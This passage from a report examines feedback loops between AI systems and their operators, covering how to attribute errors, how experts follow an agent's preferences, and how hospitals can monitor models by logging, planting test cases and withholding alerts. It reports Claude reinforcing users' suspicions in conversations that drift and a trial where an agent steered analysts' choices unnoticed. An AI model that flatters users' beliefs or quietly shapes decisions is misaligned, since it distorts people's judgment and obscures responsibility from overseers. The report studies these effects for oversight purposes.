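The evidence that people and models influence each other is better within a single conversation. In most of the groups of conversations where Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users sought confirmation of a suspicion, Claude provided it, and users built on the answer. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) offers a theory of such cycles, in which the system acts to keep the user in the conversation while the user's messages constrain and correct it, but doesn't measure how often they happen. The model's weights stay fixed during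 a conversation, so such a cycle can occur without affecting the next version.

None of these studies measured both how users change the model and how the model changes users. Cursor has documented a model that changes every few hours in response to its users, but not whether the users' standards changed. The Copilot study followed users but didn't track how their responses affected a new model.

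Limited access to data is probably one reason for the gap. Anthropic acknowledges that outside researchers have to choose between analyses by the companies, which often address the companies' questions, and public datasets, which contain more casual use. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage. Researchers studying mutual adaptation would also need to know which users' responses the company had used to train each version of the model.

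## Why errors are hard to attribute

When patients on a ward monitored by an AI model deteriorate and nobody helps them, the hospital will want to know whether the model or the staff failed. Error attribution means working out how much the model, the operator and their interaction each contributed to a bad outcome. A feedback loop makes this difficult because the model's failures may have caused the staff's, or the other way round.

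### Dividing up a loss

Suppose a model's alerts once caught 80% of deteriorations on a ward and staff acted on 60% of those alerts, so staff responded to 48% of all deteriorations. Two years later, the alerts catch 70% and staff act on 40% of them, so staff respond to 28%. An analyst can divide the 20-point drop between the model and the staff by changing one figure at a time.

| | Loss from the model | Loss from the staff |
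|---|---|---|
| Change the model's figure first | 6 points (48% to 42%) | 14 points (42% to 28%) |
| Change the staff's figure first | 4 points (32% to 28%) | 16 points (48% to 32%) |
| Average | 5 points | 15 points |

The order matters because a missing alert costs less if staff would have ignored it anyway. The average over all possible orders is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people or things that produced it. If *s* is the model's sensitivity, *a* is the share of alerts that staff act on, and 1 and 2 mark the earlier and later figures, then:

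model's share of the loss = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) × (*a*₁ + *a*₂) / 2

staff's share of the loss = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) × (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2

The calculation treats the two declines as unrelated, but one may have caused the other. Staff may have acted on fewer alerts because more of them were false. Or engineers may have retrained the model on records in which staff had dismissed correct alerts, which taught it to miss similar patients. A manager who saw only the result would probably conclude that the staff were three times as much to blame as the model.

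| What happened | Points due to the model | Points due to the staff |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the staff got worse for unrelated reasons | 5 | 15 |
| The model got worse, and staff responded less because of that | 20 | 0 |
| Staff responded less, and retraining on their overrides made the model worse | 0 | 20 |

All three explanations fit the same four percentages, so no formula that uses only those percentages can determine which is correct. If the ward had lost several nurses, blaming either the model or the remaining staff would be unfair. The 70% may also be wrong, because successful treatment can lower a model's recorded sensitivity even if the model hasn't changed.

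Putting the old model back wouldn't quickly show what caused the decline. If staff still acted on 40% of alerts, they would reach 32% of the patients at risk, a gain of only 4 points. If the worse alerts had caused the whole decline, staff might slowly regain their trust and reach 48% of those patients again. A four-week trial could easily end before that happened and make the model look almost irrelevant.

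### Tracing an effect through the clinician

The ward example concerns a trend, but investigators often have to explain what happened to one patient. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this. In its example, an AI and a clinician treat a patient with sepsis over several rounds. In each round the AI recommends a treatment, and the clinician either lets it go ahead or overrides it with another.

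Suppose the AI recommended treatment C, the clinician accepted it and the patient died. If the patient would probably have lived had the AI recommended treatment E, then C looks like the AI's mistake, even if E was no better. E might have looked so wrong that the clinician would have rejected it and ordered something that worked.

To tell these cases apart, the researchers first work out what the clinician would have done, then and later, if the AI had recommended E. They then replay the case with the AI's actual actions, including the recommendation of C, but with the clinician's actions from the imagined case. The clinician-specific effect is:

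chance of survival in the replay − chance of survival in what actually happened

The patient died, so the last term is zero. Suppose the clinician would have rejected E and ordered a treatment that worked. The clinician orders that treatment in the replay too, and the patient lives, so the whole benefit of recommending E came through the clinician. Suppose instead that E was the cure and the clinician would have let it go ahead. In the replay the clinician lets C go ahead, and the patient dies. The effect through the clinician is then zero, and C really was the worse recommendation.

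Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients with four vital signs, 20% of whom had diabetes. The AI and the clinician chose among eight combinations of antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They aimed to keep each patient alive for 20 rounds or discharge them earlier. To give the clinician reasons to disagree, the researchers trained the AI on slightly wrong probabilities, which made antibiotics seem more effective than they were and vasopressors less effective.

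A trust parameter, μ, set how willing the simulated clinician was to accept the AI's recommendations unchanged. For each level of trust, the researchers took 100 treatments that had failed and looked for single actions that, if changed, would have given at least an 80% chance of avoiding the failure. They found 9,197 such changes across all levels. Avoiding the failure meant only that the patient would not have died at that point, so some patients might still have died later.

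When μ was 0.6, which the researchers consider a high level of trust, close to 40% of these changes to the AI's actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. An investigator who asked only whether a different recommendation would have saved the patient would often have blamed the AI's choice of treatment, even though that recommendation would have helped mainly by changing what the clinician did.

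The average effect through the clinician shrank as the clinician's trust in the AI grew, and reached zero when the clinician accepted everything. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the measure could therefore help show, from treatment records, how much a clinician trusts an AI.

An older approach, path-specific effects, traces an effect along chosen arrows in a diagram of causes. In a simulation, one version gave a positive effect through the clinician even when the clinician never overrode anything. Another version can miss an effect through the clinician. If a clinician ignores the AI's recommendations and takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition, this version always gives an effect of zero, even if a different recommendation would have kept the patient out of critical condition and so changed what the clinician did next.

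### What the method assumes

Records alone can't show what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. Two causal models can fit every record equally well but differ on whether a particular patient would have lived. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume "noise monotonicity". Roughly, this means that outcomes can be ranked and that better luck never leads to a lower-ranked outcome, whichever treatment the patient gets. The assumption fails if, for example, an unrecorded gene makes a patient respond well to one drug and badly to another.

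In a separate simulation, where the researchers knew the correct order, assuming a wrong one could cause large errors. The sepsis results, however, changed little when they tried five other random orders. That is reassuring for the sepsis simulator, but it doesn't show that the assumption holds for real patients.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, extended the method to divide up the whole effect of an action. In their example, a simulated treatment fails after the clinician accepts the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had ordered vasopressors instead, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. The effect divides as follows:

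0.82 = 0.374 through later decisions + 0.446 through the patient's condition

About 46% of the benefit would therefore have come from how the clinician and the AI acted afterwards, and the other 54% from changes in the patient's condition.

The Shapley value then divides the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that changing only the clinician's later actions would add 0.20 to the chance of success, and changing only the AI's would add 0.10. The remaining 0.074 requires both to change. Averaging each one's contribution over the two orders in which the changes could be made gives the clinician 0.237 and the AI 0.137.

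This decomposition also assumes that the clinician and the AI follow fixed policies, meaning that the probability of each action in a given situation doesn't change over time. This assumption is reasonable for one patient over 20 rounds, but not for a ward over two years, when each false alarm may lower the staff's trust and each retraining changes the model.

An analysis of a death in the second year would take the staff's trust in the alerts at that time as given. It would attribute the failure to respond entirely to the nurse, and not to the hundreds of earlier false alarms that had led the nurse to ignore alerts. Researchers could include trust in their description of the situation, along with a rule for how alerts change it, but the answer would then depend on that rule, and studies of alert fatigue support different rules.

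### Whether responsibility has to add up

Shapley shares always add up to the whole effect. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed an account without this requirement in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They define a contributor's degree of responsibility as:

1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that contributor.

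If an AI recommends the wrong drug and a doctor approves it, the patient would have been safe if either had done better. No other change is necessary, so *k* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. The Shapley value gives each of them half. If a model instead misses a patient on a night when the nurse would have ignored an alert anyway, correcting one failure would have helped only if the other had been corrected too, so *k* is 1 and both accounts give the model and the nurse half each.

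The two accounts suit different purposes. A hospital that wants to divide a decline between its causes needs shares that add up to the whole, as Shapley shares do. But if the hospital adds a second doctor who also approves the wrong drug, the first doctor's Shapley share falls from a half to a third, although that doctor did the same thing as before. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, both doctors and the AI are fully responsible, which better fits the idea that a careless check is no less serious because someone else was careless too.

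Chockler and Halpern also separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew beforehand. Suppose a nurse knows only that 5% of a system's alerts are correct, and that responding to a correct one always prevents the patient from deteriorating. If the nurse ignores an alert that turns out to be correct, the nurse's responsibility is 1, but the degree of blame is 0.05. This seems too lenient if checking takes two minutes and the patient could die, because the definition doesn't account for the effort of checking or the severity of the harm it could prevent.

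Neither account removes the difficulty on the example ward, because applying either one requires knowing what the staff would have done if the alerts had been better, and the hospital doesn't know that.

### What experts say about their own decisions

A possibly easier approach is to ask operators how much the AI influenced them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in October 2026) reports a randomized trial of how experts respond to an agent's preferences and how they explain their choices afterwards. The 50 participants had experience of estimating cause and effect from data. Each worked with Claude Code for about an hour to assess an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended whether to expand or end it.

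Participants made four choices that had no single right answer: whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, which of two statistical methods to use, which farms to include, and how to weight them. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

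Participants chose the option that the agent favored 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favored it. If nobody deliberately chose against the agent's preference, then about 72 of every 100 choices depended on the coin flip that set that preference. Another 14 matched the preference but would have been the same without it. So when a participant agreed with the agent, there was an 84% chance (72 out of 86) that the agent had made the difference, but nobody could tell from a single choice which group it belonged to.

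The direct effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend what the agent favored, but this could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.069). The agent may still have influenced the recommendation indirectly. The preferences it had been assigned for the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so a second study needs to confirm the result.

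The agent could influence participants without deceiving them. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

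Afterwards, participants remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody suspected that the researchers had assigned the agent's preferences. Participants who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

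An investigator who read these explanations would find sensible arguments and usually no sign of the AI. Participants may still have known that it influenced them, since people asked why they chose a statistical method normally give reasons without saying who suggested them. When asked directly about ownership, nearly half of participants did not rate the recommendation as more their own, so many probably recognized that the agent had contributed. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether participants were persuaded or simply went along.

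People also misjudge such influence when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students', but the students admitted this and the agents largely denied it. Experience apparently made the agents better at explaining their valuations but no less influenced by the listed price.

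The trial of data analysts has several limits. It used one task with invented data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Just under a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. An agent told to argue for one side may also be more persuasive than an ordinary one.

Even without instructions to favor anything, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Thousands of analysts could therefore receive the same preference, with no random assignment to reveal its effect. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. The trial is good evidence against relying on this assumption, at least for choices on which the expert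 has no settled view.

The choices were all defensible, so the trial measured influence rather than error. Influence on defensible choices is harder to notice because, as KIberblick points out, a review that looks only for mistakes won't find any. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) adds that the code and calculations can all be correct while the conclusion depends on choices the analyst barely considered. A transcript would at least show who first proposed an option, which the analyst's own explanation usually wouldn't.

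### When a better model makes the team worse

An update can improve a model and still lead to more wrong decisions, because operators have learned when to trust the old version. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 cases right, and its 20 mistakes all concern patients with kidney disease. Doctors have noticed this, so they accept its answers for everyone else and judge the kidney patients themselves, getting 18 of those 20 right. Together, the doctors and the model get 98 cases right.

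Engineers then release a version that gets 90 cases right, including all the kidney patients, but makes 10 new mistakes among the other 80. Until the doctors learn about the change, they continue as before.

| | Model alone | Other patients, model's answer accepted | Kidney patients, doctor's answer | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 right | 80 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 98 right |
| Update with new mistakes | 90 right | 70 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 88 right |
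| Update without new mistakes | 90 right | 80 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 98 right |

The first update makes the model 10 points better and the team 10 points worse. A reviewer would see that the model's accuracy had gone up, while the doctors were rejecting 2 correct answers and accepting 10 wrong ones. The doctors hadn't changed what they did, but the reviewer would naturally conclude that they had become careless. The doctors could soon learn to trust the new model on kidney patients, but the team would then get only 90 cases right unless they could also recognize the new mistakes.

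*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem and measures an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In the example, the update with new mistakes has a compatibility of 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, and the other has 100%. The paper's experiments with people showed that a more accurate but incompatible update can lower a team's performance.

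In tests on three prediction tasks (reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk), ordinary retraining didn't produce compatible updates. The proposed remedy is to penalize new errors more heavily during training. This usually involves a trade-off, because the most accurate new model may not be the most compatible.

Their experiments used a simplified task in which people quickly learned a model's weak points. Real operators may have only a vague idea of where a model fails, and an update then makes less of their knowledge outdated. The problem should be worst for people who know their system well. It also depends on how often the system changes. Users of a coding agent that gets new weights every five hours, as Composer did, may have little time to learn its weaknesses before they change.

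### Blaming the last person who acted

After an accident, the operator's mistake is usually the easiest one to find, because it came last and somebody's name is in the log. David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study how people work with complex technology, described how this happens when organizations introduce powerful systems that are hard to see into. Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, applies their sequence to generative AI. It has six steps:

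1. The technology gives people new capabilities.
2. Others come to expect more of them, so they use it, and it brings new complications.
3. They develop workarounds to cope with the complications and meet the expectations.
4. The technology's designers did not foresee the complications or the workarounds.
5. A situation arises that the workarounds can't handle.
6. The workarounds had hidden the complications from everyone else, so people looking back see a system that was running smoothly until somebody made an error.

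In one of Allspaw's examples, programmers use AI to write code. They have to review more code than before, and it is harder to review than code they wrote themselves. They make up private rules, such as never letting the agent change the code that checks users' identities. But they are expected to produce more, so they start to skim. When a vulnerability gets through, people who weren't involved conclude that "the developer should have caught that in code review."

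In another example, staff edit AI-written messages to customers. After a long run without major problems, they edit less and shorten their checklists, until a message goes out with a promise the company can't keep. The company concludes that they should have proofread more carefully. Nobody counts the mistakes they caught earlier, because those never reached a customer.

Allspaw constructed these examples to illustrate the sequence, so they don't show how often it happens. The sequence is also flexible enough to fit many accidents after the fact. Its most useful point for attribution is that good workarounds remove the evidence of the faults they correct. A company could test this by asking programmers to spend a few weeks recording every AI mistake they fix, then comparing the total with the number in its incident reports.

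The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the person nearest the accident can absorb the moral and legal responsibility, even though they may have had little control over how the system behaved. This protects the technology and the organization behind it.

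Operators are sometimes at fault. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety operator was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about their tendency to become complacent. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company but charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

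The operator's conduct was a serious failure, and a more attentive person might have prevented the death. But Uber could have expected some operators to lose concentration during hours of watching a car that mostly drove itself. Neither party's failure excuses the other's. This is easier to express with Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility than with shares of a fixed total.

An error is easier to attribute if we ask how other competent people would have acted with the same information, workload and time. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command, so firing one programmer for doing the same would do little to prevent the next accident. If only 2% had approved it, the programmer's own conduct would explain much more. A common failure, such as speeding, can still be blameworthy, but if most of an organization's staff fail in the same way,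 their replacements probably will too.

A wrong attribution can also become part of the feedback loop. If managers on the example ward blame staff for 15 of the 20 lost points, they may order more training and require a written reason for every override. If the real cause was a rise in false alarms, these measures would leave the number of false alarms unchanged and add work to each one. Staff might well start accepting alerts on screen without going to the patient, because that would be the quickest way to avoid writing a reason. The recorded response rate would then rise, and the managers would reasonably conclude that they had been right to blame staff.

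## How to detect the loop and break it

A feedback loop removes some of the evidence that would reveal it. A decision made after reading the model's answer doesn't show what the operator would have decided alone, and a successful treatment leaves no record of what would have happened without it. Most remedies collect this evidence for a small random sample of cases, because collecting it for every case would cost too much or mean giving up the system's benefits.

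### Recording what operators saw and thought

The easiest remedy is to log whether the operator had opened the model's output before deciding. Engineers can then separate blind judgments from assisted ones, both in decisions that become labels and in approvals that become rewards. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 scored much higher against assisted labels than against blind ones, so a score based on a mixture would be hard to interpret.

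Logging whether operators decide before or after seeing the AI's output requires little more than recording when they open the output and when they enter a decision. But an operator can open a screen without reading it, and may decide without the output mainly when a case is easy or urgent. Withholding the output until after the decision in a random share of cases would make decisions made with and without it comparable.

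In a stronger version, operators record their own judgment before they see the model's. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance without lowering accuracy. This first answer also gives engineers a label that the model hasn't influenced, even if the operator then changes their mind. People often change their answers, as the data analysts in Anthropic's trial did.

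The main drawback is the time it takes. If a first judgment takes a minute, recording one for each of 1,000 cases takes almost 17 hours, but recording one for a random tenth of them takes less than two.

Karraz and Shahin argue that this remedy can't help when the system raises no alert. They propose the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe. In their thought experiment, an AI finds 95% of lung nodules, and radiologists have to record their own reading first only for the scans it flags. The rule does nothing for the 5% the AI misses, and when the radiologist also misses one, the hospital records it as the radiologist's error.

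A radiology department could solve this by requiring a first reading of every scan. The problem is harder to solve on a ward, where nothing prompts a nurse to record a judgment about a patient without an alert. Karraz and Shahin offer omission trust as a hypothesis and haven't measured how common it is.

### Checking what the alerts leave out

When alerts decide which cases get a label, the direct remedy is to examine a random sample of the unflagged cases. In the earlier example with two equally risky groups of applications, officers skimmed the 1,000 marked low risk and found 20 of the 100 false ones. If they closely read a random 100 of those 1,000 applications, they would find about 8 false ones, which implies that reading the whole group closely would turn up about 80. That is four times the 20 on record and the same number they found in the group marked high risk.

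Sampling takes far more checks when the event is rare. The bank in the fraud example misses 60 frauds a day among 99,900 unflagged payments, so 200 random checks a day would find about one every eight days. Suppose half of the missed frauds are among the 2,000 payments that scored just below the threshold. Checking a random 200 of these would find about three a day, and each would count as ten in the training data because the bank checked one in ten. The bank should still draw some checks from all unflagged payments, or a new kind of fraud with low scores could go unnoticed. The urn correction for police patrols also adjusts for a known chance of being examined.

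The sample also has to include outputs that an automated filter removes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses systems in which a second AI model, the "judge", accepts or rejects the first one's outputs. It recommends reviewing random and high-risk samples of both rejected and accepted outputs, because the judge's criteria may miss a particular harm.

### Planting cases with known answers

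Random checks measure what the system misses. To measure what the operator misses, a team can plant test cases, as Anthropic did in its test with dangerous commands. Planted cases are useful whenever habits affect approvals or settings, because they can distinguish a careful approval from a careless one.

With about 80 planted cases before a change and 80 after it, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. The team could spread these cases over several months, but it would need many more to judge each person separately.

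An error planted to test operators must be harmless if someone accepts it. This is easy to ensure for a command that never runs, but difficult for a false report that a patient is deteriorating, which could take a nurse away from a real emergency. Planting errors also makes them more common than usual, and people may look harder when they expect to find something, so the measured catch rate is probably too high, especially if operators know about the tests.

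### Hiding some alerts at random

Withholding a random share of the alerts is the most informative remedy for changed outcomes. The system still scores every patient and records who would have triggered an alert, but it randomly selects which alerts to send to staff.

On the example ward, the model flags 135 of every 1,000 patients. Without alerts, 40 of the 135 would deteriorate, and with them staff prevent 12 of those deteriorations. If the hospital hides half of the alerts, it should find:

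| | Share of flagged patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|
| Alert hidden | 30% |
| Alert shown | 21% |
| Difference | 9 percentage points |

The first figure measures the model's accuracy, as its positive predictive value when nobody responds to its alerts. The difference between the two figures measures the effect of showing the alert. Randomization makes the two groups alike on average, even in unrecorded ways, so the hospital doesn't have to work out why a doctor treated one patient and not another.

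The patients with hidden alerts also provide clean data for retraining. Engineers can combine their records with those of unflagged patients, counting each patient with a hidden alert twice because the hospital hid half of the alerts. This works as long as staff don't neglect patients who have no alert.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a formula for the minimum number of cases in such a test. They assign predictions at random and check whether the outcomes differ. If *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the rates of the outcome in the two groups, each group needs at least:

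*N* = 3.84 × [2(*r*₀ + *r*₁) − (*r*₀ + *r*₁)²] / [2(*r*₀ − *r*₁)²]

For the ward, this gives about 183 patients per group, but a test of that size would detect the difference only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 370 per group, or 740 flagged patients in total. A ward with 4,000 admissions a year, like the one at St. Michael's, would take about 16 months to reach that number if it flagged patients at the same rate.

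Detecting smaller effects requires far more patients. If staff prevented only 10% of the deteriorations that the model flagged, as Colacci and colleagues estimated for CHARTwatch, each group would need about 3,600 patients. The same ward would take more than 13 years to collect the data, so hospitals would have to pool theirs. Measuring the model's accuracy is much easier, since 100 hidden alerts are enough to estimate the positive predictive value to within about 9 percentage points.

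Staff may also learn from the alerts they see and apply the lesson to patients whose alerts are hidden, which would make the two groups too similar. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* points out that a prediction model often changes a physician's whole routine. Hospitals can avoid this by randomizing wards instead of patients, but patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so the test needs more patients.

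Hospitals have already run tests like this. In *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions*, researchers at the Huntsman Cancer Institute randomly divided 1,236 patients into a "hold out" group for measuring the model's accuracy and a group for testing it in real use. The pediatric trial in *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events* randomized more than 17,000 patients through the medical record system, without significant outside funding. It found no benefit from the model-guided advice, which the hospital couldn't have learned from the model's accuracy alone.

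### The objection to hiding a warning

An obvious objection is that a hospital shouldn't hide a warning that might save someone's life. In the example, hiding 370 alerts would lead to about 33 deteriorations that staff could have prevented. Hiding only a tenth of the alerts would reduce that number to about 20 with the same statistical power, but the test would take just over four years.

One reply is that patients whose alerts are hidden may lose nothing, because nobody knows whether many of these alerts help. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found that the alerts were not associated with lower mortality, although they were associated with less progression of the injury. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 2,208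 patients, found that an alert changed patients' care without improving their outcomes.

Ethics boards have sometimes accepted this reasoning. *Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical costs* describes a kidney alert trial with 6,030 patients in which the boards waived consent. They judged that the alert was unlikely to affect patients' welfare and that telling patients about their kidney injury would contaminate the comparison group. According to *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent*, US rules allow a waiver only if the research involves no more than minimal risk and meets other conditions.

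The stronger the evidence that an alert works, the harder it is to justify hiding it as a minimal risk. Unity Health Toronto, for example, credited its CHARTwatch alerts with preventing deaths, so it could hardly call hiding them a minimal risk.

In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose training the next model on records from a holdout set, a random group of people for whom nobody calculates a score. This method applies even when the alerts work. People in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score, but without their records every later patient may get a worse score. On the example ward, alerts prevent 48 deteriorations a year among 4,000 admissions. If a tenth of patients had no score, about five of those deteriorations would no longer be prevented, whereas retraining on contaminated records could stop the alerts entirely,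 and then none of the 48 would be prevented.

The best size for the holdout set balances the two losses. If *N* people need either a score or a place in the holdout set, *n* are held out, *k*₁ is the average harm without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average harm with a score trained on *n* people, then:

total harm = *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated an optimal holdout set of 10,271 pregnancies, or 2.6%. They used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more training cases, so a real program would need its own calculation. The calculation also lets benefits to others outweigh harm to one person, which some people reject when the harm is serious.

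Two compromises reduce the harm. A hospital can hide alerts only near the threshold, where the predicted risk is lowest among flagged patients and doctors are least sure that an alert is worthwhile. The hospital can then learn whether the threshold is in the right place, but it learns little about alerts for the sickest patients. Or a hospital can stagger the rollout, introducing the system to wards in a random order. Every ward eventually gets it, and no one has to turn off an alert that staff already rely on. But the comparison ends when the last ward joins, so it can't supply clean data for retraining three years later.

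Random withholding can also help with the settings channel. Before switching off an alert that doctors usually override, a hospital could hide it for a random half of patients and compare outcomes between the two groups. NYU Langone made a similar comparison with its vaccination reminders, by week instead of by patient.

### Repairing records after the fact

If a hospital has never withheld an alert, engineers have to correct the records they already have. The simplest method is to drop the contaminated cases, but this had mixed results in the simulations for CHARTwatch and those by Vaid and colleagues.

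Reweighting keeps the untreated patients and gives each one extra weight to represent similar patients who were treated. If doctors treat 80% of a certain kind of patient, each untreated one counts as five. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. If doctors leave some patients untreated because they look well, and the records don't show that, the weighting counts the healthiest patients five times.

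Reweighting also becomes less reliable as staff trust the model more. If doctors treat 99% of flagged patients, each untreated patient has to represent 100, and if they treat all of them, there is nobody to reweight. Random withholding avoids both problems because the hospital sets the probability itself.

Another approach is to include treatment as a variable and predict the risk both with and without it. For the transplant patients in the earlier example, such a model could predict an 18% chance of survival with ECMO and 0% without, instead of a misleading 9%. Doctors need both numbers to decide on treatment. But if doctors give a treatment mainly to the sickest patients, the model may wrongly predict that the treatment is harmful. The model also can't estimate a treatment's effect in a group where nobody received it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that hospitals often don't record whether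 a risk score prompted a treatment.

### Getting labels from someone else

Finding the model errors that operators accepted requires independent labels, such as a biopsy result or the opinion of an expert who hasn't seen the model's answer. A small sample can be enough to reveal a large problem. The firm in the earlier example measured a false positive rate of 9% when the real rate was 50%. If independent experts reviewed randomly chosen cases until they had found 50 that were truly negative, the model would typically have flagged about 25 of those. The margin of error would be 14 percentage points, small enough to rule out a rate of 9%.

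The same method works for assistants trained on approval. Engineers could review a random sample of accepted code in depth, or ask users to rate advice again after they have acted on it. These signals are imperfect, but they add information that the original approval didn't contain.

Teams can also use a fixed set of expert-labeled cases to check each new version of a system. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends combining such a set with reviews of fresh cases, because old cases can't show whether the system works for current patients.

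Experts' time is expensive, so some hospitals use another AI to produce labels. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports with a language model, compares them with an imaging model's predictions and sends disagreements to people for review. The paper warns that the extracted labels may be wrong. They are also not independent of the imaging model's predictions if the radiologist saw those predictions before writing the report. The labels would then match the predictions wherever the radiologist had accepted an error, and nobody would review those cases.

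### Why drift monitoring isn't enough

Many teams rely on monitoring for drift, a change over time in a model's data or in the relationship between its inputs and outcomes. A typical monitor raises an alarm when measured accuracy falls. But accuracy can fall because the model has gotten worse, or because the patients have changed, staff behave differently or treatment has improved.

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model used at Vanderbilt University Medical Center to predict suicidal thoughts or attempts. The model had typically flagged 19 patients for each one who later had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. In February 2021 the typical number jumped to 136 because the hospital had begun to use the model for a much broader group of patients. Among the original group the number was 22, so the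 model's performance for those patients had hardly changed.

In the other example, a model that predicted readmissions seemed to overestimate them more and more over the last year of monitoring. The hospital may have been getting better at preventing readmissions, or the model may have been becoming less accurate, and the monitoring data weren't enough to tell which.

Hidden alerts would help distinguish between such explanations. The table shows what the example ward would observe after different changes. Its sensitivity figures come from patients who had no alert or a hidden one.

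| What changed | Deterioration after a shown alert | Deterioration after a hidden alert | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 30% | 80% |
| The model got worse | 14% | 20% | 60% |
| Fewer patients were at risk | 14% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment after alerts improved | 14% | 30% | 80% |
| Staff stopped responding | 30% | 30% | 80% |

An ordinary monitor measures only the alerts that were shown. It would report the same fall to 14% whether the model had got worse, patients were healthier or treatment had improved. If staff stopped responding to alerts altogether, it would report an improvement from 21% to 30%.

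Statisticians have developed monitors that account for treatment, for cases where withholding isn't possible. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that a hospital can sometimes monitor an algorithm using only its untreated patients. The method checks whether patients with a given predicted risk still have the outcome as often as before, rather than tracking overall accuracy. It adds up the discrepancies over time and raises an alarm when the total becomes too large to attribute to chance. It works if doctors' treatment choices depend only on recorded information, or if any bias in those choices stays constant.

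Mutual adaptation can violate the second condition, because staff who lose trust in a model may start to choose patients differently. Too much trust can also delay an alarm. In one of the simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the model then became inaccurate mainly for high-risk patients. Few of those patients remained untreated, so the monitor had little data for detecting the error.

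*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared six monitoring methods that adjust for treatment with a naive one that doesn't. The study simulated a model that predicts hospital readmissions and doctors who could respond by scheduling a follow-up appointment. The naive method was the fastest to detect a problem that affected everyone, partly because appointments that prevented readmissions had already lowered the model's measured accuracy, but it was among the slowest in other situations.

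The best method checked whether predictions were too confident for any subgroup, given the care each patient received. It worked about as well with ordinary records as with randomized treatment, which is encouraging for hospitals that can't randomize. But the simulation assumed that the records contained everything relevant about doctors' choices, and a hospital can't verify this from the records.

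### The 2026 consensus paper

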